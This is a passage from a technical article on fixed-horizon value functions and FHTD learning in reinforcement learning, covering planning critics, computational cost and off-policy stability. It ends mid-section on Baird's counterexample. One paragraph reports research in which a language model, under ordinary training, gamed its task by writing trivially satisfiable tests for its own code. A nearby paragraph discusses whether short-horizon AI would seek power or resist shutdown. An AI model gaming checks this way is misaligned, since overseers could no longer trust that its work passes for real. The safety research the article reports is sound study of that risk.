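# Fixed-horizon value functions as short-range critics in planning

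## What is a fixed-horizon value function?

In reinforcement learning, a fixed-horizon value function predicts how much reward an agent will collect over only its next h steps. An ordinary value function covers all future rewards, usually giving less weight to distant ones.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from reward rather than from worked examples. At each step, the agent is in some *state*, its situation at that moment, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, a number that may be positive, negative or zero. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment on, and a *value function* gives the average return from each state when the agent follows a given policy. Some tasks come in episodes that end, but others never stop,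 and their return could grow without limit. Most methods therefore multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

Programs commonly learn value functions by *bootstrapping*, which means moving one prediction towards a target that contains another prediction. The target might be the reward just received plus the predicted value of the next state. Learning from the difference between successive predictions in this way is called temporal-difference learning.

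A *planner* is a program that simulates the consequences of possible actions before it commits to one. It simulates a limited number of steps, called the *search depth* d, and a state where the simulation stops is a *leaf*. A *critic* is a learned function that estimates the value of the future beyond a leaf. For example, a chess program might look six moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. With a fixed-horizon critic at the leaves, the planner counts rewards over d simulated steps and h predicted ones, a *window* of L = d + h steps. It leaves out the *tail value*, which is the reward that would come after the window. Many planners carry out only the first action of the plan and then plan again over a window of the same length, which is called a *receding horizon*. A planner is *myopic* if it chooses actions without regard to rewards beyond a stated number of steps. Whether a fixed-horizon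 critic makes a planner myopic is harder to determine than this definition suggests.

### The definition, with numbers

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, define the fixed-horizon return from time t as

$$G_t^h = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{h-1} R_{t+h}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time t. If the episode ends before h steps, the sum stops at the episode's last reward. The value $v^h(s)$ is the average of this return when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy. The value $q^h(s,a)$ is the same average when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. A zero-step return contains no rewards, so $v^0$ is zero in every state.

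The formula still contains γ, but discounting is no longer needed to keep the sum finite, because a sum of h bounded terms is always finite. So γ can be 1 even in a task that never ends, which makes the fixed-horizon return an undiscounted sum of rewards.

Suppose that the next four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 10, and that nothing follows them.

| | Weight on step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Value |
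|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Horizon h = 3, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Horizon h = 4, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| No cut-off, γ = 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | about 5.2 |

Extending the horizon from three steps to four raises the value from 1 to 11. If another action sequence gives a reward of 2 immediately and nothing later, an agent using the three-step value will choose it, because 2 is more than 1. An agent using either the four-step value or the discounted value will wait for the reward of 10.

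The difference between the two fixed-horizon values, 11 − 1 = 10, is the reward at step 4. De Asis and colleagues point out that an agent with a value for every horizon can recover the expected reward at each future step by subtracting the values of neighbouring horizons. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, a 2025 paper, uses the same family of values to explain when a policy's expected outcomes will occur. The single number 5.2 does not show when the reward arrives, since an immediate reward of 5.2 would have produced the same value.

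### Cutting off the future and fading it

Researchers often treat a discount factor γ as setting a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, because a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step lasts that long on average. De Asis and colleagues used this rule in one experiment to match discounts to fixed horizons, pairing 0.875 with 8 steps and 0.979 with 48. By the same rule, a discount of 0.75 has a nominal horizon of 4 steps.

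The nominal horizon of a discounted value function is only an average, so rewards beyond it still count. With γ = 0.75, the weights on all future steps add up to 4, and the first four steps account for about 2.73. The other 1.27, or roughly 32% of the total, lies beyond step 4. This share grows as the discount gets closer to 1, reaching about 34% for a nominal horizon of 8 steps (γ = 0.875) and approaching 37% for longer horizons.

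Other definitions of a discount's horizon have the same problem. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* suggests an effective horizon at the point where the weight before it roughly equals the weight after it, so about half of the weight lies outside the horizon by definition. For γ = 0.75, this horizon falls in the third step, when the running total of the weights passes one half.

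Even these percentages understate the difference, because a large reward can still decide a choice when its weight is small. With a discount of 0.75, a reward of 1,000 at step 20 adds about 4.2 to the value, which still outweighs a reward of 1 at the first step. A four-step value is the same whether the reward at step 20 is 1,000, a million or minus a million.

With γ = 1 and a horizon of four steps, a reward of 10 counts as much at step 4 as at step 1, but counts for nothing at step 5. The agent therefore has no reason to collect a reward sooner within the horizon, though a discount below 1 can give it one. *Explorations in the Foundations of Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, 2024), a doctoral thesis that extends the 2020 paper, uses γ in roughly this way, to express a preference about timing rather than to set the range of the prediction.

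### Deadlines and n-step targets

The phrase "fixed horizon" has several meanings in the literature, and two of them are easy to mistake for the one above.

One setting is a task with a deadline. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Initial Pure Exploration* (2017) studies an "episodic fixed horizon MDP" (Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards). Every episode lasts H steps, and the policy depends on the step number as well as the state. The paper uses h for the current step, so its value function sums rewards from step h to step H, whereas the h in $v^h$ is the number of steps left. De Asis gives the example of an agent that must gather as many resources as it can and be home within an hour, so the right action at a given spot changes as time runs out. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the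 standard continuous control benchmarks have such a time limit, yet most value functions trained on them ignore the time left, even though little reward can remain near the end of an episode. In its experiments, a value function that took the remaining time into account did better across environments.

A fixed-horizon critic can be used in a task of any length, because the horizon is part of the solution method and not of the task. In the earlier example, the rewards were 1, 0, 0, 10. If the task had a three-step deadline, then after the agent moved one step, two steps would remain, both with reward 0, and the agent would never receive the 10. With a three-step fixed horizon in an ongoing task, the window moves with the agent. After one step it covers the rewards 0, 0 and 10, so the value of the new state is 10, which includes a reward that was outside the window one step earlier.

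The other source of confusion is the *n-step target*, a common device in ordinary temporal-difference learning. It adds up n observed rewards and then appends the estimated value of the state reached after them:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

An n-step target includes a fixed number of observed rewards, but its last term is an ordinary value estimate of everything that comes later. In the example, a three-step target with γ = 1 and an accurate V is 1 + 0 + 0 + 10 = 11, while the three-step fixed-horizon return is 1. Changing n alters how much of the target comes from observed rewards and how much from an estimate, but the target still covers the same future. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) nonetheless calls such updates "fixed-horizon" and argues that they obscure critical short-range decisions. Its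 objection is to these updates, not to value functions that leave out rewards beyond the horizon.

The term "fixed-horizon" can also mislead in planning. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) contrasts fixed-horizon planning, in which the agent commits to a whole block of actions, with receding-horizon planning, in which it refreshes its predictions every period. The fixed-horizon planner still optimizes an infinite-horizon discounted return, so "fixed" describes how long the agent sticks to a plan. A method called fixed-horizon is not short-range in the sense used here if a reward at step h + 1 can change its target.

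### Where the idea came from

The mathematics behind fixed-horizon value functions dates from the 1950s. Dynamic programming, developed then, solves a task with a deadline by working backwards. It finds the best action when one step remains, uses that result to find the best action when two remain, and continues back to the start. The value for h remaining steps is therefore computed from the value for h − 1, and $v^h$ obeys the same relation. The terminology also overlaps. *Tensor Low-rank Approximation of Finite-horizon Value Functions* (2024) uses "FHQ-learning" for a version of Q-learning, a standard method for learning to act, designed for tasks with a deadline. De Asis and colleagues use the same name for their own method, which doesn't assume a deadline.

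In 1988, Richard Sutton described how to learn such a chain of predictions from experience. His example was a forecast of rain a week ahead, which a program could learn by also forecasting rain six days ahead, five days ahead and so on down to tomorrow. He did not test the procedure. De Asis and colleagues, including Sutton, attribute this to the computation and storage it needs, which grow in proportion to the longest horizon H.

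Sutton and Tanner (2015), in *Temporal-Difference Networks*, first published in 2004, tested networks in which each prediction can learn from a different one. They simulated a random walk over seven states and built a chain of 25 predictions, each learning from the next shorter one, to predict whether the walk would be at one of its two ends exactly n steps later. The comparison method waited for the actual outcome each time. When both methods processed the same data repeatedly until they settled, the chain's typical error on 25-step predictions was 0.129 after 50 steps of experience, compared with 0.297 for the method that waited. When the methods instead updated after every step, neither was clearly better. The chain predicted a single observation at a single future moment, whereas a fixed-horizon value adds up all the rewards along the way.

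The 2020 paper brought these pieces together and proposed fixed-horizon values for tasks of any length. Its abstract describes "a new kind of value function", which somewhat overstates the novelty. De Asis acknowledges in the thesis that the function matches the one for deadline tasks, and says the novelty is in using it where no deadline exists. Even this use had a precedent, as De Asis credits Li and Littman with suggesting in 2008 that finite-horizon methods could give approximate solutions to other kinds of problem. The 2020 paper's contribution was an argument for why making H separate predictions is worth the extra work.

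### Why anyone would want a short-range critic

That argument was about stability. Ordinary temporal-difference learning can diverge, with its estimates growing without limit, when it combines bootstrapping with *function approximation* (a compact formula or neural network in place of a table of values) and *off-policy learning* (learning about one policy from data that another produced). Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*. A fixed-horizon value bootstraps only from a shorter horizon, never from itself, which removes the feedback loop. De Asis and colleagues treated a long fixed horizon as an approximation to the whole future, not as a way to limit foresight, and mentioned using fixed-horizon critics to guide a separately learned policy only as a direction for later work.

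People who work on AI safety value the short range itself, because an agent that gains nothing from later rewards has less reason to prepare for them, for instance by tampering early on with whatever will measure its performance later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use a horizon of one step, training agents on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will prove. In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were trivial to satisfy, while the short-range version avoided this. However, an agent trained this way will also miss good strategies that its overseer does not understand, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for present systems. Their result supports the motive for a short-range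 critic, but they applied the horizon in training and did not test a planner that uses such a critic.

Not everyone agrees that a short horizon is safer. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that giving AI systems short-term interests could backfire, though it also reports the view that such systems are less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. In its economic model, a powerful system with a long horizon has a stake in human welfare because people keep producing things of value to it, while a short-sighted system is more inclined to grab resources in harmful ways. The model is about a superintelligence rather than a planner that looks a few steps ahead, but part of the worry applies to both, because a planner that counts only four steps of reward gains nothing by preserving something that yields reward at the fifth.

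## How is a fixed-horizon critic learned?

A program that learns a critic with horizon H by bootstrapping usually has to learn one for every shorter horizon too, because each critic supplies the targets for the next longer one. De Asis and colleagues call the basic algorithm *fixed-horizon temporal-difference learning*, or FHTD, and it predicts how much reward a given policy will collect. A second version, *FHQ-learning*, also learns which actions are best.

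### One-step FHTD

The program keeps a separate estimate $V^h$ for each horizon from 1 to H, while $V^0$ stays at zero in every state. Suppose the agent leaves state $S_t$, receives the reward $R_{t+1}$ and arrives in $S_{t+1}$. For each horizon, the program computes a target

$$\hat{G}_t^h = R_{t+1} + \gamma V^{h-1}(S_{t+1})$$

and moves its old estimate part of the way there:

$$V^h(S_t) \leftarrow V^h(S_t) + \alpha\left[\hat{G}_t^h - V^h(S_t)\right]$$

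The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The observed reward covers the first of the h steps, and $V^{h-1}$ estimates the total from the remaining h − 1 steps. Ordinary temporal-difference learning has the same form but uses a single V in place of both $V^h$ and $V^{h-1}$.

For example, take a chain of three states in which the agent always moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C to the end of the episode. It receives a reward of 1 on leaving A, 0 on leaving B and 5 on leaving C. With γ = 1, the correct values are:

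| State | Reward on leaving | $V^1$ | $V^2$ | $V^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The $V^1$ column repeats the rewards. Each entry in a later column is the state's own reward plus the next state's entry in the column to the left, so $V^2(B) = 0 + V^1(C) = 5$ and $V^3(A) = 1 + V^2(B) = 6$. Nothing follows C, so its value is 5 at every horizon.

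A program that starts with every estimate at zero needs several episodes to fill in this table. Suppose α = 1, so that each update sets the estimate equal to its target. After the first episode, the estimates at all three horizons are 1 for A, 0 for B and 5 for C. During the second episode, the two-step and three-step values of B rise to 5. The agent has already left A by then, so $V^3(A)$ reaches 6 only in the third episode. If the rewards were noisy, α would have to be smaller and learning would take longer.

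Accuracy therefore spreads upwards from the short horizons. $V^0$ is exact from the start, and $V^1$ learns from observed rewards alone. Once $V^1$ has settled, $V^2$ has a steady target, and so on up to H. De Asis notes that updating the shortest horizon first within each step can help. For instance, if the agent walks into a wall and stays where it is, $V^2$ can learn from a $V^1$ that already includes the latest reward.

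The same structure makes it easy to lengthen the horizon later. A program with good values up to H can add $V^{H+1}$ and bootstrap from the values it already has. It can also freeze each value function once it looks accurate and then train the next one. De Asis compares this to the common practice in deep reinforcement learning of keeping a copy of the network fixed while it supplies targets.

### FHQ-learning

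To choose actions, the program needs a value for each action in each state. FHQ-learning replaces the target with

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{h-1}(S_{t+1}, a')$$

and moves $Q^h(S_t, A_t)$ towards it, with $Q^0$ at zero everywhere. The maximum picks out the next action with the highest estimated value over the remaining h − 1 steps. $Q^h$ therefore estimates the most reward the agent could collect, on average, in h steps that begin with the given action.

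The best action can depend on the horizon. In the earlier example, taking the immediate reward of 2 is best at horizons of one, two or three steps, and waiting for the 10 is best at four or more. The agent can take only one of these actions, so the program must learn some of its values from behaviour that is not best for their horizon. Fixed-horizon control is therefore off-policy, even when the agent never explores and always takes the best action for horizon H.

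The one-step target handles this mismatch because it uses only the reward and the next state, then takes the maximum over next actions regardless of which one the agent takes. The best action at horizon h depends on the values at shorter horizons but not longer ones, so adding a longer horizon doesn't change the existing policies.

In most of their control experiments, De Asis and colleagues had the agent take the action with the highest $Q^H$, apart from occasional random moves. In the thesis, De Asis also tried taking the action that was best at the largest number of horizons. Neither agent follows the plan that $Q^H$ evaluates. That plan takes the action that is best over the next H steps, then the one that is best over the remaining H − 1, and so on, whereas an agent that acts on $Q^H$ looks H steps ahead every time. $Q^H$ estimates the best H-step return available, which may differ from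 what this agent will collect.

### How often do the horizons disagree?

De Asis and colleagues measured the disagreement in 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds. In each, the agent could move in four directions on an 8 by 8 board and stayed put if it tried to leave. The reward for entering a square was a whole number from −3 to 3, chosen at random for each square, and episodes never ended. A horizon of 64 was long enough to identify the optimal policy. The researchers computed the best action for every horizon exactly, without learning, and counted how often it matched the best action at 64 steps. The mismatches were concentrated at the shortest horizons, and longer horizons mostly agreed with the 64-step horizon.

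These boards probably favour early agreement. Rewards are everywhere and no square is more than 14 moves from any other, so even a fairly short horizon covers the trip to the best part of the board. If the only large reward were 40 steps away, an agent could prefer something else at every horizon below 40. Another reason for caution is that *Finite Horizon Q-learning* (2021) reports experiments on randomly generated tasks with a deadline, in which the best actions were generally quite different at the first, middle and second-to-last stages. The grid-world result matters for how much computation learning requires, because the less demanding methods skip most of the horizons.

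### The cost of H value functions

One-step FHTD stores H value functions and updates all of them after every step. Running the updates in parallel avoids much of the delay, but they then no longer run in order from the shortest horizon to the longest. De Asis also mentions making each step longer. For example, if a video-game agent repeats every action for four frames, a horizon of 64 steps covers 256 frames.

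*n-step FHTD* reduces the number of value functions. It adds up n observed rewards before it bootstraps, and then uses the value for a horizon n steps shorter:

$$\hat{G}_{t:t+n}^h = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V^{h-n}(S_{t+n})$$

This target ends with $V^{h-n}$, so it still leaves out every reward after step h, unlike the ordinary n-step target. The program needs values only for horizons n, 2n, 3n and so on up to H. If n does not divide H, the first horizon is shorter. For example, with H = 10 and n = 4, the program learns horizons 2, 6 and 10.

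De Asis and colleagues count the additions needed to sum the rewards and the updates to the value functions, which gives n − 1 + H/n operations per step. For H = 64:

| n | Value functions | Operations per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 |
| 8 | 8 | 15 |
| 16 | 4 | 19 |
| 64 | 1 | 64 |

Setting n = √H minimizes the number of operations, at 2√H − 1. (De Asis's thesis gives the count as n + H/n, but its stated minimum is also 2√H − 1, which fits only the formula used here.) This comparison assumes a table of values, where a lookup takes almost no computation. With a large neural network, each evaluation takes far more computation than adding up rewards, so the number of separate value functions may matter more than the total in the last column.

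The bottom row of the table is *fixed-horizon Monte Carlo*, which adds up the next H rewards and moves a single value function towards the sum. This suits a program that needs only the longest horizon, since the method doesn't require learning the shorter ones. However, it can't update a state until H steps later, and a sum of many random rewards varies more than one reward plus a settled estimate.

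De Asis and colleagues tested this trade-off on a 5 by 5 chequered board with H = 32. Entering a square gave 1 or −1 depending on its colour, reaching either of two opposite corners gave 11 and ended the episode, and the agent moved at random. Early in training, versions that used more observed rewards had smaller errors because they relied less on value estimates that were still poor. The one-step version eventually caught up. The agent was learning about the policy it was following, the case where observed rewards are most trustworthy.

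### Why the saving does not carry over to control

An n-step target contains rewards from n actions that the agent took. This works for prediction if the agent was following the policy being evaluated. For control, the actions after the first should be the best ones for horizons h − 1, h − 2 and so on. The program can't check this because finding the best action for h − 1 steps requires $Q^{h-1}$, which it didn't learn in order to save computation.

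A similar problem arises in ordinary Q-learning. In *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that when learning from recorded data, each extra action a target follows adds a bias if the recorded behaviour is poor. They extend the target through a recorded action only if the critic's estimate for it is at least as high as for the best of several alternatives, and otherwise use a one-step target. Their single critic can evaluate the action at any step, but a fixed-horizon learner that stored only horizons 8, 16, 24 and so on would lack the values needed for the same comparison.

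The grid-world result suggests a compromise, which De Asis and colleagues proposed but did not test. The program would learn every horizon at first, where the best actions differ most from one horizon to the next, and only some of the later ones. With H = 64, it could learn horizons 1 to 8 individually and then 16, 24 and so on up to 64, for 15 value functions in total. If the best actions are much the same at the later horizons, an agent following the 64-step policy will mostly take the right actions for the skipped horizons too. Exploration would still distort the targets, because an agent that acts at random one time in ten makes at least one random choice among the seven later actions of an eight-step target about 52% of the time.

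### Blending different numbers of steps

*FHTD(λ)* avoids having to choose a single n by blending targets of different lengths. A parameter λ sets the balance: λ = 0 gives one-step FHTD, λ = 1 gives fixed-horizon Monte Carlo, and the program can change it during learning. The blended target, written $B_t^h$ here, mixes the next state's own blended target with the next state's estimate:

$$B_t^h = R_{t+1} + \gamma\left[\lambda B_{t+1}^{h-1} + (1-\lambda)V^{h-1}(S_{t+1})\right]$$

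In practice, the program updates its estimates before the whole target is available. It computes the current error at each horizon and uses it to adjust the estimates for states the agent visited earlier, with smaller adjustments for states visited longer ago. A state visited three steps ago needs a horizon three steps longer to include the same reward, so an error at horizon 5 updates that state's estimate at horizon 8.

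Ordinary temporal-difference learning can blend n-step targets by keeping a running summary of past states, and the computation this takes doesn't depend on how many rewards the targets include. FHTD(λ) has to match each of the H horizons with up to H past states, so its computation grows with H². The pseudocode of De Asis and colleagues makes H(H + 1)/2 updates per step, or 2,080 for H = 64. FHTD(λ) also needs all H value functions. On the chequered board, it was less stable than n-step FHTD at large step sizes, which the researchers had expected because the derivation of FHTD(λ) assumes that the values are not changing. De Asis suggests that blending only a few well-chosen n-step targets might reduce the computation.

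Keeping every horizon solves the problem with control. The control version, FHQ(λ), passes an error further back only while each action along the way was the best one for its horizon. It can check this because it has all the necessary Q-functions, but keeping them all loses the saving from n-step learning.

### One network with many outputs

A neural network can share its early layers across horizons and give each horizon its own outputs. De Asis and colleagues did this in a simulated lunar-landing task, training one network to minimise the average squared error across 64 horizons. Sharing layers violates their stability argument's assumption that the horizons are separate, but it avoids running 64 networks.

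How much the extra outputs enlarge the network depends on its size, though De Asis says they usually add little. The best version in the landing task had two hidden layers of 256 units, and the task has four possible actions, so 64 horizons require 256 × 64 × 4 = 65,536 output weights. That equals the number of weights between the two hidden layers and makes the network nearly twice as large as one with a single value per action. The same outputs would be a minor addition to a network with millions of weights.

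Other recent systems share less across horizons. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) describes a system with a separate network for each of ten horizons. The networks are stored together for batch processing but share no trained weights. *Short-to-Long* (2026) uses four networks whose discounts correspond to nominal horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network passes its internal features to the next longer one, but errors in the longer network's predictions can't change the shorter one's weights. This arrangement might also suit FHTD, which has the same one-way dependence, although its horizons are fixed rather than discounted.

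### Finding out when rewards will arrive

The shorter horizons are also useful in themselves, because subtracting neighbouring values shows when rewards will arrive. In general:

$$V^h(s) - V^{h-1}(s) = \gamma^{h-1}\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+h}]$$

In the three-state chain, the values of A are 1, 1 and 6, and the differences recover the rewards 1, 0 and 5. If γ is below 1, the program must also divide each difference by $\gamma^{h-1}$, which magnifies errors at long range. With γ = 0.9, an error in the difference at step 30 becomes about 21 times larger.

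The subtraction works only if both values describe the same policy, so it can fail with FHQ-learning. If the choice is between an immediate reward of 2 and a sequence of rewards 1, 0, 0, 10, the best three-step return is 2 and the best four-step return is 11. The difference is 9, but neither option gives a reward of 9 at any step. To recover the timing of the rewards, the program has to fix a policy first and then learn its values with FHTD.

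Ruggeri and colleagues took this approach in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. They trained a simulated taxi to collect and deliver a passenger without running out of fuel. Each move had a 10% chance of being held up by traffic. They then replaced the reward with a signal equal to 1 when a chosen event occurred and 0 otherwise, so the difference between the values at neighbouring horizons gave the probability of that event at the last step of the longer horizon. From one starting position with 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi probably collecting the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and finishing at about steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, they showed it refuelling first and collecting the passenger from about step 18.

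Ruggeri and colleagues compared these probabilities with exact ones and called them accurate. The average squared error was below 0.0006 for every type of event, but the largest single errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy would choose and from about 0.2 to 0.78 for actions it would not. An error of 0.78 in a probability can reverse an explanation. The errors were mostly underestimates, which the researchers attributed to starting every value at zero and passing low estimates from shorter horizons to longer ones. The same thing happens in the chain, where $V^3(A)$ stays too low until $V^2(B)$ has risen.

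### Changing the weight on each step

A program can also build a different weighting of future rewards directly into the targets. To predict the average reward per step instead of the total, De Asis and colleagues use

$$\frac{1}{h}\left[R_{t+1} + (h-1)\,V^{h-1}(S_{t+1})\right]$$

For A in the chain, the three-step average is (1 + 0 + 5)/3 = 2. Averages stay on a similar scale however long the horizon is, which may make them easier for a single network to represent.

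Another target produces *hyperbolic* weighting, in which the weight on a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

$$V^{h-1}(S_{t+1}) + \frac{R_{t+1}}{1+k(H-h)}$$

The constant k sets how steeply the weights fall. With k = 1 and H = 3, the weights on the next three rewards are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the value of A is 1 + 0 + 5/3, or about 2.67. Ordinary bootstrapping from a single value function multiplies by the same discount at every step, so it cannot produce these weights. Hyperbolic weights also need a cut-off, because they add up to infinity over an endless future. However, only the longest horizon has the intended weighting. The one-step value of C, for example, is 5/3 instead of 5, because it serves as the third step of a longer prediction.

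### How much experience does it take?

De Asis and colleagues conjecture that FHTD never needs more experience than ordinary temporal-difference learning to reach a given accuracy, even though each horizon depends on the one below it. Their reasoning is that if both methods start from the same values, the longest-horizon estimates match the ordinary ones exactly for the first H − 1 steps. The only difference at the start is that $V^0$ is fixed at zero, and its influence reaches one more horizon with each update.

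They tested the idea on a random walk over 19 states in a row. The walk began in the middle and moved left or right at random until it left either end. One end gave a reward of −1 and the other gave a reward of 1. Both methods learned from the same experience, with a step size of 0.5 and horizons up to 100, and they averaged the errors over 10,000 runs of 2,000 steps. The errors at short horizons levelled off quickly. As the horizon grew, the learning curves approached the ordinary method's curve but did not cross it.

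The researchers measured each horizon against its own correct values, which are easier to learn at short horizons. At a horizon of one step, the correct value is zero in 17 of the 19 states, because only the two outermost states can produce a reward on the next move. So the result does not show that a short-horizon critic estimates the full return better. It fits the conjecture at long horizons, where the two methods learn nearly the same values, but it comes from one small task with one step size and values stored in a table.

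The conjecture remains unproved. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound for Q-learning in tasks with a deadline, but a method that first builds a model of the task can achieve a bound H times smaller, which is the best possible. The Q-learning bound assumes that each round draws a fresh sample for every state, action and time step, because the task's rules may change between steps. FHQ-learning instead uses each observed step to update all H horizons at once, so the bound does not apply to it directly. The bound also does not compare the fixed-horizon method with the ordinary one.

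## Why does it stay stable where ordinary off-policy learning can diverge?

In ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning, raising an estimate can also raise its target, creating a feedback loop. Taking each target from a shorter horizon breaks this loop and keeps the estimates finite. The estimates can still be inaccurate, because an error at a short horizon can grow as it passes to longer ones.

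### The deadly triad

Each part of the deadly triad is useful. Bootstrapping lets a program learn before it has seen the whole return, function approximation lets it handle more states than it could list, and off-policy learning lets it reuse data from other behaviour. Any two are usually safe together. For example, TD learning with a table of values converges under mild conditions, and in 1997 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that it also converges with linear function approximation if the program learns about the same policy that produced its data.

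That simple kind is *linear* function approximation, which describes each state by a list of numbers called features. It estimates a state's value by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding the results. States that share features also share weights, so updating the estimate for one changes the estimates for the others.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives an example with two states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and the discount is 0.99. Every reward is zero, so the correct value of both states is zero. The single feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so a weight w gives the value estimates w and 2w, which are exactly right when w = 0.

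Suppose w starts at 1. An update from state 1 has the target 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, which is 0.98 above the current estimate, so with a step size of 0.1 the program raises w to 1.098. But this also raises the estimate for state 2, so the target for state 1 is now about 2.17, and the gap has grown to nearly 1.08.

Updates from state 2 instead lower w slightly, because the target there is 1.98 and the estimate is 2. An agent moving through this world would spend almost all its time in state 2, so these small reductions would eventually bring w to zero. In the example, however, 99% of the data come from state 1. Behaviour can't differ because there is only one action, but the mix of states in the data differs from the mix the agent would meet, and this mismatch makes off-policy learning dangerous. The weight diverges whenever state 1 supplies more than about 4% of the data.

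Researchers have proposed several other remedies. *Gradient TD* methods minimise a different quantity, which guarantees convergence but tends to slow learning. *Emphatic TD* gives some updates more weight to correct the mix of states, but its updates can vary so much that learning becomes unreliable. Fixed-horizon learning keeps the ordinary update and changes where the targets come from.

### What the fixed horizon changes

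Averaged over the data, the linear TD update is

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(b - A w)$$

Here w is the vector of weights, b depends on the rewards, and the matrix A determines how each update depends on the current weights. If there is only one weight and A is positive, w converges to b/A when the step size is small enough. If A is negative, w moves away from b/A at an increasing speed. With many weights, the updates are stable if A is *positive definite*, which means that $w^\top A w$ is positive for every nonzero w.

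For ordinary TD learning,

$$A = \Phi^\top D\,(I - \gamma P)\,\Phi$$

The matrix Φ has one row of features for each state, and I is the identity matrix. D contains the share of the data that comes from each state, and P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy that the program is learning about. If the data come from that same policy, D and P fit together and A is positive definite. Otherwise it may not be. In Kang's example,

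$$A = 0.99 \times 1 \times (1 - 1.98) + 0.01 \times 2 \times (2 - 1.98) \approx -0.97$$

With a step size of 0.1, the average update multiplies w by about 1.097, so a weight of 1 passes 10,000 after 100 updates.

FHTD has separate weights $w^h$ for each horizon. Its average update is

$$w^h \leftarrow w^h + \alpha\,(b^h - A w^h), \qquad A = \Phi^\top D\,\Phi, \qquad b^h = b + \gamma\,\Phi^\top D P\,\Phi\, w^{h-1}$$

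The policy's transitions P are now in $b^h$, where they multiply the weights of the shorter horizon. A now contains only the features multiplied by themselves and by the sampling shares, which can't be negative. In the two-state example, A is 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 2² = 1.03.

The weights then converge one horizon after another, as the values in a table do, and here they all reach zero. This happens even though the data are as unbalanced as before and the program still bootstraps.

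De Asis and colleagues describe this matrix as always positive definite. Strictly, this holds only if no features are redundant in the states the data cover. If two features always rise and fall together, for example, some combinations of weights have no effect on the estimates. The updates leave those combinations unchanged, so they do not cause divergence.

### Finite estimates can still be wrong

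The transitions still affect the answer through $b^h$. In the two-state example, if $w^{h-1}$ is fixed, $w^h$ settles at

$$\frac{0.99 \times 2.02}{1.03}\, w^{h-1} \approx 1.94\, w^{h-1}$$

where 2.02 is 0.99 × 1 × 2 + 0.01 × 2 × 2, the average product of a state's feature and the next state's feature. Any lasting error in $w^1$ therefore nearly doubles at each longer horizon.

| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
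|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to horizon 1 | 1 | 1.94 | 3.77 | 14.2 | about 390 | about 298,000 |

Lasting errors can come from noisy rewards, from training that stops too early or from features that cannot represent the correct values. The example has this last problem when the rewards are not zero. If every step gives a reward of 1, the correct ten-step value is about 9.56 in both states, but a single weight cannot produce that value for both because their features are 1 and 2.

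The best compromise for these data is a weight of about 9.4, which fixed-horizon Monte Carlo would learn by summing ten observed rewards at a time. One-step FHTD converges, but to a weight of about 792. Its estimate for state 1 is more than 80 times too large, and its estimate for state 2 is double its estimate for state 1. Both methods use the same features and the same unbalanced data, so the extra error comes from the chain of bootstrapped predictions.

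Shortening the chain helps. With five-step targets, the program learns only horizons 5 and 10, and the weight at horizon 10 settles at about 13.8. This gives n-step FHTD an advantage for prediction in addition to saving computation.

The same multiplier explains why a *target network* (a frozen copy of the value function that supplies the targets between refreshes) does not stop ordinary TD learning from diverging here. Kang shows that if the program trains fully between refreshes, each refresh starts a new regression problem, and that in cases like the two-state example the sequence of solutions can still diverge. Each refresh multiplies w by 1.94, as each extra horizon does in FHTD. FHTD stops after H multiplications, while the program with a target network keeps multiplying. FHTD is therefore stable in this example for any chosen H, but its errors grow without limit as H increases.

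### Baird's counterexample

Leemon Baird published the standard test problem for off-policy divergence in 1995. It has seven states and two actions. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. All rewards are zero. The program must evaluate the policy that always goes to the seventh state, using data from a policy that also takes the other action.

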